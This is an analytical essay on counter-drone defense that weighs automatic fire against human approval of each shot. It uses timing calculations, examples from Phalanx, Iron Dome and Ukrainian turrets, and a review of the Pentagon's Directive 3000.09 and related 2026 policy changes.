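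Army investigators concluded that the weapon was a jet-powered Shahed, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). Radar did not detect it, and no alarm sounded. The Army still found that "every effort" had been made to prevent casualties, but some soldiers' sworn statements in the same report conflict with that finding, according to the Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

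The evidence favors the soldiers' account. One survivor described the post's drone defenses as "none." Two officials said the port had no American C-RAM, a rapid-firing gun that can destroy rockets and drones at short range, according to IBTimes UK's *US Officials Question 'Makeshift' Facility in Kuwait After Troop Deaths*. In a letter to Central Command, Senator Tammy Baldwin (2026) cited reports that the command had too few counter-drone systems to send one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Baldwin that nobody had denied a request for one.

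The radar had no track, so neither a person nor a computer had anything to identify, and automatic fire could not have helped. The avoidable error was giving the all-clear, because an empty screen is good evidence of safety only if the radar would have shown the threat, and radars often miss low-flying drones. The next morning Kuwaiti forces shot down the three F-15Es, so within about a day defenders in Kuwait had both missed a real threat and fired on friendly aircraft.

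### How many seconds a crew has

A drone detected at distance $R$ and flying straight at the base at speed $v$ arrives after

$$t = \frac{R}{v}$$

A drone flying at 50 meters per second arrives 60 seconds after it is detected at three kilometers. If it is flying at 40 meters per second and is detected at one kilometer, it arrives in 25 seconds.

The defense has to fit three tasks into that time. Ahmad and colleagues' radar classifier took an average of nine seconds to label a drone correctly. This estimate assumes the operator then needs 15 seconds to check the track and approve a shot, and the effector needs 10 seconds to aim, fire and reach the target.

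| | 50 m/s, detected at 3 km | 40 m/s, detected at 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Time until impact | 60 s | 25 s |
| Classification | 9 s | 9 s |
| Human decision | 15 s | 15 s |
| Effector | 10 s | 10 s |
| Time left | 26 s | 9 s too late |
| Time left without the human decision | 41 s | 6 s |

In the first case, the crew destroys the drone 1.3 kilometers away, which leaves time for another attempt if the first fails. In the second case, the drone hits the base while the operator is still deciding or the shot is on its way. An automatic system would stop it about 240 meters from the base.

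The three tasks take 34 seconds with a person and 19 without, so automatic fire changes the outcome only when the drone arrives between 19 and 34 seconds after detection. For a drone flying at 40 meters per second, that means detection at roughly 760 to 1,360 meters. At shorter distances the automatic system is also too late, and at longer distances a person has time to fire. These distances increase with speed, to about 2.9 to 5.1 kilometers for a jet-powered drone flying at 150 meters per second.

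### Ten drones and one operator

Now suppose ten drones arrive at the same moment. The software can classify them all at once, but the operator considers them one by one while the effector deals with those already approved. The defense finishes with drone number $n$ after

$$9 + 15n + 10 \text{ seconds}$$

That is 49 seconds for the second drone and 64 for the third. With 60 seconds available, the operator stops two, and eight get through. Other arrangements do better:

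| Arrangement | Stopped, with 60 s | Stopped, with 25 s |
|---|---|---|
| One operator approves each shot, one effector | 2 | 0 |
| One operator approves the whole group at once, one effector | 3 | 0 |
| Automatic fire, one effector | 5 | 1 |
| Automatic fire, two effectors | 10 | 2 |
| One operator approves the whole group at once, four effectors | 10 | 0 |
| Five operators, each with an effector | 10 | 0 |

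The figures are optimistic because they hold only if every shot hits and each effector can reach the drones as soon as it is free. A gun with a range of one kilometer has only 20 seconds to fire at drones flying at 50 meters per second. It would stop two of the ten drones no matter who authorized the shots.

Removing the operator therefore raises the number stopped from two to five, and the effector then limits any further gain. Approving the group with one decision keeps a person involved but requires two more effectors than automatic fire. It also makes a mistake more serious, because a friendly aircraft among the ten would be approved along with the rest.

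### The argument for automatic fire

When detection comes late, requiring human approval in practice prevents defenders from firing, because some drones reach the base before anyone can act. The brigade in Iraq and Syria usually detected larger drones several minutes away, but terrain or busy airspace sometimes hid them until they were seconds from impact. An attacker can also launch a quadcopter from just outside the fence. IBTimes UK reported that in some earlier incidents, drones were inside the perimeter before alarms sounded.

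Attacks by many drones at once make this worse. The brigade faced more than 170 attacks, but the drones mostly came in ones and twos, while Russia has launched dozens at Ukraine in a single strike. Software does not slow down at the tenth track, and it does not get tired at the end of a 12-hour shift as the crew at Tower 22 did.

The likely harm from a mistake also changes during an attack. When many drones are heading for a base, an unknown fast track is far more likely to be hostile than on a quiet night. If commanders keep friendly aircraft out of a small zone around the base, a wrong shot there may destroy only a bird or a replaceable drone, while a missed drone may kill people in their beds. Under those conditions, requiring human approval before firing protects very little and could lead to many deaths.

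The argument holds for a cleared zone, late detection and a mass attack, but Tower 22 met none of these conditions. An American drone was landing there when the enemy drone arrived, and the radar could not classify either. An automatic gun relying on that radar would have needed some other way to avoid shooting the American one. The crew also had about four minutes, seven times as long as the tasks in the example take. They needed someone to look at the object and sound the alarm.

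### Buying time instead

Earlier detection gives the operator more time. In the example, one operator with one effector needs 169 seconds to stop all ten drones, so the radar would have to detect them about 8.5 kilometers away. The four minutes at Tower 22 would have been enough. The brigade's interceptor missiles could reach beyond ten kilometers in favorable terrain, so that distance is plausible.

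However, a longer range brings more clutter. Tripling the radius multiplies the area by nine, and the number of birds and vehicles the system must sort out grows by roughly the same factor. Better radars are also scarce, as Tower 22's refused request shows, and no radar can detect a drone behind a hill.

Adding operators shortens the queue. The brigade attributed much of its success to teams of nine or more who worked in one room, watched several radars, checked for friendly aircraft and warned the base. But smaller outposts may not have enough trained people to staff such a team on every shift, and mobile units try to keep their command posts small. Extra operators also cannot help when a drone arrives before anyone has time to make a decision.

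Better software can shorten the decision while leaving it to a person. On early versions of the brigade's radar software, checking a track and firing could take up to 14 mouse clicks. At one click a second, that would use nearly all of the 15 seconds allowed for the decision in the example. If a better display cut the decision to five seconds, stopping a single drone detected at one kilometer and flying at 40 meters per second would take 24 of the 25 seconds available. The operator would stop it only 40 meters from the base, where debris could still be dangerous, and the second drone would get through.

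## How fielded systems divide the decision to fire

Weapon designers have mostly dealt with the shortage of time by leaving one decision to a person and automating the rest, though they differ on which decision.

| System | Who selects the target | Who permits firing | Time for a person to stop a wrong shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's gun, in automatic mode | Computer | The crew, by switching the mode on | About 6 seconds |
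| Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defense | Computer ranks the threats | The crew | Seconds |
| SMASH, a computerized rifle sight | Soldier | Soldier, by holding the trigger | Until the rifle fires |
| Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret | Computer | Official accounts conflict | About 5 to 18 seconds |
| A Ukrainian frontline turret | Computer | The operator, with one button | No shot without the button |
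| A Ukrainian interceptor drone | Operator | The operator, by ordering the attack | Unclear after launch |
| A jammer triggered by a detection | Computer | The crew, by switching the mode on | None before it starts |

The times are rough estimates. The Phalanx figure assumes a missile that covers its last 1.5 kilometers at 250 meters per second. The Sky Sentinel figures assume a gun range of one kilometer and target speeds of 200 to 800 kilometers per hour, the speeds its developers mention.

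### Phalanx and its land version

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun that defends a ship against missiles that get past its other defenses. The U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980 and describes it as the only deployed weapon of its kind that handles every step autonomously, from searching for a target to judging whether it has destroyed the target. According to *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy article by Kunstmann (2025), its designers wanted it to respond faster than a person can. The crew chooses when to switch on the automatic mode and has only seconds to abort an attack.

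*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of automation in air defense, includes two British official descriptions of the human role. In 2014 the government told the House of Lords that a human must authorize weapons release even with Phalanx. British military doctrine, however, describes an automatic mode that can destroy incoming rockets within "very limited parameters". The two statements agree only if switching on the automatic mode counts as authorization. In that case, one authorization covers every object that enters the defended zone until someone switches the mode off.

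Phalanx has made several well-known mistakes:

- In a 1989 exercise, the gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone and fired again as it fell. Rounds struck another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed one person aboard.
- During the 1991 Gulf War, the gun on USS Jarrett fired at chaff, the metal strips that ships release to decoy missiles. Four rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri, which had released the chaff.
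- In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down the American A-6 that was towing its practice target. Both aviators survived.

In the 1989 case, the gun identified its target correctly but endangered the ship behind the target. A crew setting up an automatic gun therefore has to consider everything its bullets could reach, as well as what might fly toward the gun.

Leaving automatic fire off can also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, a mode in which it does not fire by itself.

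The Navy's Phalanx gun is also the basis of the land-based C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. C-RAM's ammunition destroys itself in the air, so fewer live shells fall on the surrounding area. Automatic fire is easiest to justify against this kind of target, because a mortar round carries no one and follows a steep arc that no aircraft flies. But the current Phalanx also has a camera that lets it engage drones, helicopters and other aircraft, so its crew can't assume that a target is uncrewed.

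### Iron Dome

Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land. It disregards rockets heading for empty ground and ranks the others, and the crew controls the launch of interceptors. The computer does most of the sorting, and it can do this well because an unguided rocket follows a predictable curve.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have judged this arrangement differently. According to Bode and Watts, Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that people supervising such systems can at most accept or override the computer's plan within seconds. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch helped found, concluded that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions instead of people, and a person can override them.

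Two of Iron Dome's mistakes show where those reasons are weak. In March 2018 it launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, an error the Israeli military blamed on overly sensitive settings. Nobody was hurt, but the crew evidently did not stop the launches in time. In May 2021 it shot down a small Israeli army drone during fighting in Gaza. A drone doesn't follow a fixed curve that reveals where it is going, and a friendly one can fly just like a hostile one, so the calculation that works for rockets doesn't help much.

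### The SMASH rifle sight

SMASH is a computerized sight, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, that fits on an ordinary infantry rifle. The soldier points at a drone, locks the sight onto it and holds the trigger, and the computer delays the shot until it predicts a hit. Smart Shooter presents this as keeping the soldier in control. The American and British armies have bought the sight.

The claim is largely fair. The sight's computer can only hold back a shot that the soldier already wants to take, and the soldier can cancel the shot by releasing the trigger, so the sight adds no danger of firing at something nobody chose.

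SMASH improves a soldier's aim but does not identify the target. From a few hundred meters, a friendly quadcopter looks the same as a hostile one. A soldier with an ordinary rifle would usually miss both, but a soldier with SMASH is much more likely to hit the friendly drone. Better aim therefore makes correct identification more important, especially for units under a "weapons free" order. Mistaken shootdowns may also go unrecorded, since few units would open an inquiry into the loss of one cheap quadcopter.

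### Ukrainian gun turrets

Russia launched 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, about 230 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia's Fastest Drones*. Some newer ones have jet engines. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones can cut the reaction time of mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A third of the jet-powered Shaheds evaded interception in October, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026).

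Sky Sentinel, a turret with a heavy machine gun, takes radar data, finds the drone with its own optics, and calculates where to aim. Accounts of the human role come mainly from UNITED24 Media, an outlet run by the Ukrainian government. In its May 2025 article *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones*, Kabachynskyi wrote that the turret does everything from detection to firing "all on its own". In October 2026, the outlet wrote that the operator "simply monitors the system", which would put a human on the loop.

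Neither description fits Ukraine's official position well. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine says it fields no system that selects and engages targets without human involvement. The government may count switching the turret on and watching it as involvement, as the British answer on Phalanx seems to. Kabachynskyi may also have exaggerated, since a government outlet has reason to make a new weapon sound advanced. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns of "marketing noise" in this field and argues that nobody has yet fielded a drone or robot that is autonomous from end to end. But a fixed turret that receives radar data and defends a small area needs far less autonomy than a drone that must plan its own route and find its own target.

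Sky Sentinel can evidently hit fast drones. Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat had doubted this until it shot down jet-powered Geran-5s, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*. Ihnat also credited machine vision with reducing human error, but acknowledged the gun's short range. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a paper that recommends buying similar weapons, lists bad weather as another limitation.

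It is unclear how many targets the turrets have shot down. Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, reports that the Defense Ministry credited turrets in one private project with more than 60 targets, the same figure it had given two weeks earlier for all private air-defense teams. Both figures count only successes. To judge how well the turrets identify targets, outsiders would also need to know how often they fired at birds or Ukrainian drones, or locked onto one before an operator intervened.

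Kyiv is a relatively favorable place for automatic fire. Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in 2022, and *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the first twelve turrets went where jet-powered drones had been most active. Residents still face falling wreckage, and officials have told them to keep away from windows while the turrets fire. An air-defense expert in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) says the guns fire only into the air, and that the danger comes from fragments of drones and their warheads.

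Friendly aircraft are a harder problem. Kabachynskyi writes that any drone approaching a Ukrainian city automatically becomes a target, and gives birds as the example of what the software must rule out. But Ukraine also flies interceptor drones against Shaheds in the same airspace, so a turret that accepted every drone as a target could shoot down an interceptor.

Another Ukrainian turret, which entered combat in 2026, still requires a person to approve each shot. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* reports that the software detects and tracks the drone, and the operator confirms the strike by pressing one button. More than ten frontline units use the turret. The press takes less than a second, which avoids the delay caused by the 14 mouse clicks in the American brigade's early software. But an operator who has six seconds and sees only a box around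 a dot is approving the shot almost by reflex.

Approving the target earlier could give the operator more time. A drone flying at 400 kilometers per hour crosses the last kilometer in nine seconds. If radar detects it five kilometers away, the operator could check and approve the track in the 36 seconds before it reaches that last kilometer, and the gun could fire when the drone comes within range. Like SMASH, the turret would then time a shot that a person had already chosen. The approval should lapse if the software loses the track, because the software might otherwise apply it to a different object.

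### Interceptor drones that finish the attack themselves

In June 2026 Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced an interceptor drone that automates 95 percent of the interception. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the drone had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The operator only chooses the target, and the drone then finds and attacks the Shahed by itself, according to bigmir)net's Ukrainian news report *Київ випробував автономний перехоплювач "шахедів"* (2026).

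The 95 percent figure is a poor measure of human control because the remaining 5 percent includes the choice of target. The quality of that choice depends on what the operator sees. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as part of the weapon, because the lethal decision may be made in that software. If other software has already labeled the track a Shahed, the operator may just be confirming the label, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

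The drone also has to find the chosen target again after launch, and might pick up a different aircraft nearby instead. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's announcement unless the ban covers only some weapons.

A more extreme case involved attacks on people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that around mid-2024, ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human input. Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Unlike the interceptor, those drones reportedly set out without a target chosen by a person.

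### Jamming that starts with a detection

Some electronic systems can respond as soon as they detect a drone. D-Fend Solutions, an Israeli company, advertises that its EnforceAir equipment autonomously takes over the control links of rogue drones and lands them safely. Automatic operation is attractive because the response seems mild and a person can switch the equipment off if it makes a mistake.

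In a March 2024 field exercise, a system knocked out a friendly squadron's communications in response to a radio signal that was the only evidence of a drone. The incident shows the risk of triggering this kind of response on a radio signal alone.

False alarms alone could cause considerable disruption. If each alarm started 30 seconds of jamming, the combined systems at Oslo, which raised about six false alarms an hour, would trigger about three minutes of jamming every hour in response to birds or nothing at all. The radars, at 26 false alarms an hour, would trigger 13 minutes. Anyone else using the jammed frequencies would lose them during that time.

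Taking over one drone's link affects fewer bystanders than jamming a whole band. If the system mistakes a police drone for an intruder, the police may get it back undamaged, but they lose the use of it when they may need it. Both methods are only partly reversible, because switching off a jammer does not undo a drone crash or a failed emergency call.

### Has the operator's role become nominal?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of automated air defense have made human control "meaningless" in some situations. As missiles became faster, militaries delegated more tasks to computers, and operators went from controlling weapons to supervising them. To judge a target, operators need to understand both the situation and how the computer chose the target, and Bode and Watts find that they often lack one or both kinds of understanding. They argue that by adding more automation despite this, militaries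 have quietly established a norm that a minimal human role is acceptable, which undermines negotiations on a treaty requiring meaningful human control.

Bode and Watts catalog 28 air-defense systems and examine four involved in shootdowns more closely: Patriot, the Aegis system on USS Vincennes, the launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the one that destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran. The Patriot case strongly supports their argument. The others fit less well because people ordered those launches. The Vincennes crew misread correct data from the computer, and the operator near Tehran had a misaligned radar and no contact with the command center. The catalog shows that automation spread, but not that mistakes became more common as a result. Bode and Watts support a new treaty and published the study with Drone Wars UK, a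 campaign group, though that does not affect the facts in their catalog.

The opposing argument is that human approval can make some weapons perform worse. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites ship self-defense as a task that goes less well with a human in the loop, and warns that an illusion of control can distract from other solutions. Supporters can also point out that navies have used Phalanx for more than four decades and that even campaigners have accepted it. By 2017 manufacturers had built over 850 of them for more than 20 countries, yet few mistakes are publicly known.

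That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Phalanx has seldom fired at a real missile and crews do not leave it in automatic mode all the time. Its safety may be due as much to their restraint as to the gun's ability to recognize targets. But deciding when to switch it on is also a substantial form of human control.

Bode and Watts do not think such earlier decisions are enough, because they consider control at the moment of use decisive. They want international law to require that operators understand the system and its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and can question the machine's choice of target. Whether earlier decisions can replace that control depends on how well the crew can predict what will enter the zone. A crew defending a base against mortar rounds can predict this quite well, but one defending a base where friendly drones land several times an hour cannot,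 so it needs to judge individual targets. Bode and Watts are therefore more persuasive about drones than about the munitions that navies and armies first adopted automatic fire to stop.

### Design choices that keep judgment real

*Artificial Stupidity*, a 2017 Breaking Defense article on accidents with automated systems, quotes the defense analyst Paul Scharre's warning that an inattentive supervisor provides only "the illusion of human judgment". Several design choices can make that judgment real.

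The simplest way to divide the decision is to limit automatic fire to a set zone and a set time. If two friendly drones cross the zone each hour, leaving the automatic mode on for a 12-hour shift puts 24 friendly flights at risk of being fired on by mistake. Turning it on for only ten minutes during an attack puts a third of one flight at risk, on average. The mode should also switch itself off when the time is up, so that safety does not depend on someone remembering to do it, as it did with the Patriot launchers in April 2003.

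No-fire corridors protect friendly aircraft that follow agreed routes, because the weapon cannot shoot at anything inside them. An attacker can use the same route, as may have happened in Jordan. Opening the corridor only when a friendly flight is due reduces this risk. The system could also require a person's approval to fire inside the corridor instead of banning fire there.

When automatic fire is limited to uncrewed objects, the worst likely outcome is losing a drone or a bird rather than killing a pilot. The limit has to be based on something the sensors measure, such as a size too small to carry a person. A missing IFF reply is not enough, as the Tornado shootdown showed. Size works well for quadcopters and reasonably well for Shaheds, but radar and cameras measure it poorly at long range.

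Displays should show uncertainty in a way that reflects local conditions. In the earlier example of 40 false alarms for one drone, "96 percent" beside each track would have badly misled the operator. A more useful display would show the share of similar alarms at that base that turned out to be real, along with the evidence for the current alarm. To calculate that share, the crew would have to record what each alarm turned out to be.

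When there is time, a crew can begin with the responses that are easiest to undo. It can send people to shelter and point a camera at the object, then try a takeover or narrow jamming, and fire only if those fail. Each step requires stronger evidence than the last and may also produce new evidence. A drone that flies home when it loses its link gives the crew a reason to hold fire, although a drone on a programmed route may not react. The crew has no time for this sequence when a jet-powered drone is six seconds away.

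Systems should also prepare people before handing them a decision. Igor Cherepinsky, who led an automated helicopter project at Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that designers often return control to a person when they do not know how to solve a problem, even if the person has no chance of succeeding. His software is supposed to return tasks only when the pilot is ready. A gun turret that cannot classify an object with confidence could alert the operator while the object is still distant. If a safety check blocks the shot, the display should show the reason, which the laser at White Sands did not do.

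The hardest choice is what a weapon should do when it loses contact with its commanders. A launcher that its operator could not fire without permission would have saved the 176 people on the airliner near Tehran. But if every weapon stopped working when communications failed, an attacker could disable the whole defense by jamming its radios. One compromise is to let a cut-off gun fire only at small objects flying toward the base inside a zone that commanders have already cleared. An interceptor drone that loses its link could finish attacking the target its operator chose, but break off rather than look for another if it loses track of that target.

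## American rules on who may fire at a drone

Policy and design both determine how much of the decision to fire may be left to a machine. The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapons that choose or attack targets with some independence. It applies only to Pentagon organizations. The CBP crew that fired at the balloon near Fort Bliss worked for the Department of Homeland Security, so the directive did not govern their use of the borrowed Army laser.

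### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- An *autonomous* weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon does the same, but an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur."
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

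The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to a human out of, on and in the loop.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the missile, provided that the operator decides which target to attack. The Ukrainian interceptor drone that finishes its own attack would fall into this category, as would a frontline turret whose operator approves each shot with one button. A person must therefore choose the target, but may have no evidence beyond the software's label.

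An operator can also select a group, such as "a particular flight of enemy aircraft", but not a general type of target. An operator who approves ten drones on the screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sets a gun to shoot any Shahed that appears is using an autonomous one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the Pentagon has not explained how tightly bounded a group must be. It gives the example of a tank formation that has scattered by the time the attacking drones arrive. In air defense, the approved drones might split up while a friendly interceptor flies among them, and it is unclear whether the approval would still hold.

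### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon in the three categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the U.S. government called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon. It refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

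Switching on an automatic gun can therefore satisfy the directive if the crew understands the gun and the airspace. The directive also defines weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, and sets out how officials may approve them. A Defense Department official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the text does not support this in the usual sense of the phrase.

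The flexibility of the word "appropriate" is reasonable, because a mortar round and an unidentified quadcopter call for different amounts of judgment, but it also makes the standard hard to enforce. Bode and Watts want an operator to be able to question the machine's choice of target at the moment of use, which the word "appropriate" does not require.

### Which weapons need approval from the top

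Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the undersecretary for research before development and the undersecretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design and intended use account for risks to "non-targets".

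Most counter-drone weapons can avoid this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they target only equipment, not people, and defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Similar weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

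Applied to common counter-drone weapons, the text gives these results:

| Weapon and intended use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that fires by itself at drones attacking a staffed base, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt |
| The same gun with nobody able to stop it | Autonomous | Required |
| Laser that fires only at objects its operator selects | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
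| Laser that fires by itself at drones merely watching a border, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Required |
| Jammer that starts by itself when it detects a drone | Autonomous | Exempt |

A gun with both an automatic and a manual mode counts as autonomous for this purpose, so its exemption depends on what the automatic mode is for. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for a purpose that is not exempt. For example, they would need approval to move an automatic gun built to stop a mass attack on a base to the border and use it against smugglers' quadcopters.

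The exemption for base defense largely matches the conditions under which automatic fire helped most in the earlier calculations. But the directive does not specify how many seconds make an attack time-critical, or how many a supervisor needs. If a Phalanx crew counts as supervising when it has only a few seconds to stop a wrong shot, then supervision includes cases in which a person can do very little.

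The exemption also covers the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly aircrews, since it closely describes a Patriot battery in automatic mode defending a base against ballistic missiles while operators watch. Designers of such systems can argue that the military has used them for decades and understands them well, but they could have argued the same about Patriot in 2003, when its batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

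The directive exempts jammers because their effect on the target is mild, although their main danger is to everyone else on the same frequencies. It may not apply at all to equipment that takes over a drone's control link, because it excludes "cyberspace capabilities" and a takeover could arguably count as one.

Outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon applies these categories. Its acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record whenever a program claims an exemption, but a spokesperson said the department could not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Congress now requires notice of each waiver and a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

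### The testing that exempt weapons still need

An exempt weapon must still go through a legal review and realistic testing. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an adaptive enemy and finishes each engagement within the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. An automatic gun that loses a track should therefore not search for another object outside its assigned zone.

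The display must be easy for trained operators to understand, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The laser at White Sands that shut down without showing its crew the reason seems not to meet this requirement. Once the weapon is in use, the military must monitor it for changes in its software or surroundings that require more testing. This matters particularly in drone defense, because a classifier that worked in a desert may encounter seabirds at its next base.

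The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but does not set an error rate. It adds that this does not mean eliminating risk by never engaging. It assigns the undersecretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but does not specify those thresholds.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

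The deadline passed on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. The Pentagon could have revised it without an announcement, although the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days.

The memorandum does not mention drone defense. Most defensive systems are already exempt from senior review, so loosening that review would change little for them. Weakening the testing rules would affect them much more, because testing is the main remaining check on them.

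The CSIS proposal to count target-selecting software as part of the weapon would widen the rules. They could then cover a drone-defense command system that only marks tracks as hostile and passes them to a gun crew. The change would apply the rules to labeling, the step where the Patriot mistakes began. It could also slow updates to software that has to keep up with new drones, unless the Pentagon can repeat the tests quickly.

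A week after the order, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rushed rewrite risked friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He argued that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into such an incident so that the host country would restrict or expel American forces. This is plausible for drone defense, since attackers already have reason to fly drones along friendly routes. But Gallego wrote the letter before there was a text to judge, and it does not establish that the rewrite will weaken any safeguard.

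### The defense bill in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill, finished on June 10, would write the requirement for appropriate human judgment into law. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft goes further than the directive in explaining what this involves. Under the draft, people must be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

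The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be its most useful part for drone defense, because the public cases mostly leave out near misses, and records of them would show how often crews catch a wrong label and what helps them do so.

The committee assigned the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. A legal duty to test thoroughly would do little good if the office lacked the staff.

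The House Armed Services Committee proposed extending Directive 3000.09 to AI that recommends targets or helps plan attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate still had only a committee version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The two chambers must agree on one text before either provision can become law.

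### When delay counts as a risk

Hegseth has meanwhile pushed for faster approval of counter-drone equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a September 28 memo tells officials to treat delays in processing counter-drone requests as operational risks. The memo orders a 30-day review of how the military requests radio frequencies and a single process for approving software on military networks. Approval should take days or weeks instead of months for systems that have passed testing. JIATF 401 will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments for weapon safety reviews, so that each service doesn't have to start from scratch.

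Hegseth issued a corrected version of the guidance on November 5. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF 401. The new text also sends completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel, and drops a line under which that deputy would have helped coordinate reviews before fielding. The reviews still go to the Pentagon's general counsel, so this looks more like a change in paperwork than the removal of a check. However, the legal adviser works for the organization responsible for getting the equipment out quickly.

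The argument for speed is strong where a base has no defense. Under the new memo, someone would have had to record Army Central's refusal of Tower 22's request as a risk, and that might have led a senior commander to reconsider. But only one system was available, and faster approvals alone would not have supplied another.

The memo's weakness is that it records only one kind of error. An official who delays a faulty system creates a reportable risk, while one who approves it creates none until it shoots at the wrong object. Over time, this rewards approval whether or not the equipment is ready. JIATF 401 could correct this by also recording mistaken engagements, jamming of friendly systems and shots that crews called off, and by sending those records to the officials who approved the equipment.

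The closure of El Paso's airspace shows that skipping a review can cause disruption. The review that followed was quick, since the agencies signed the April agreement about two months after the first shot.

### The FAA's review of new systems

On November 9, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced a broader agreement on testing and using counter-drone equipment in the United States. The FAA will "quickly review" proposed systems, assess the risk to aircraft and recommend ways to reduce it. If it thinks the precautions are inadequate, it can add its own, such as closing airspace. The departments did not publish the agreement. Vincent (2026) reports in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that the Pentagon declined to add anything to the press release.

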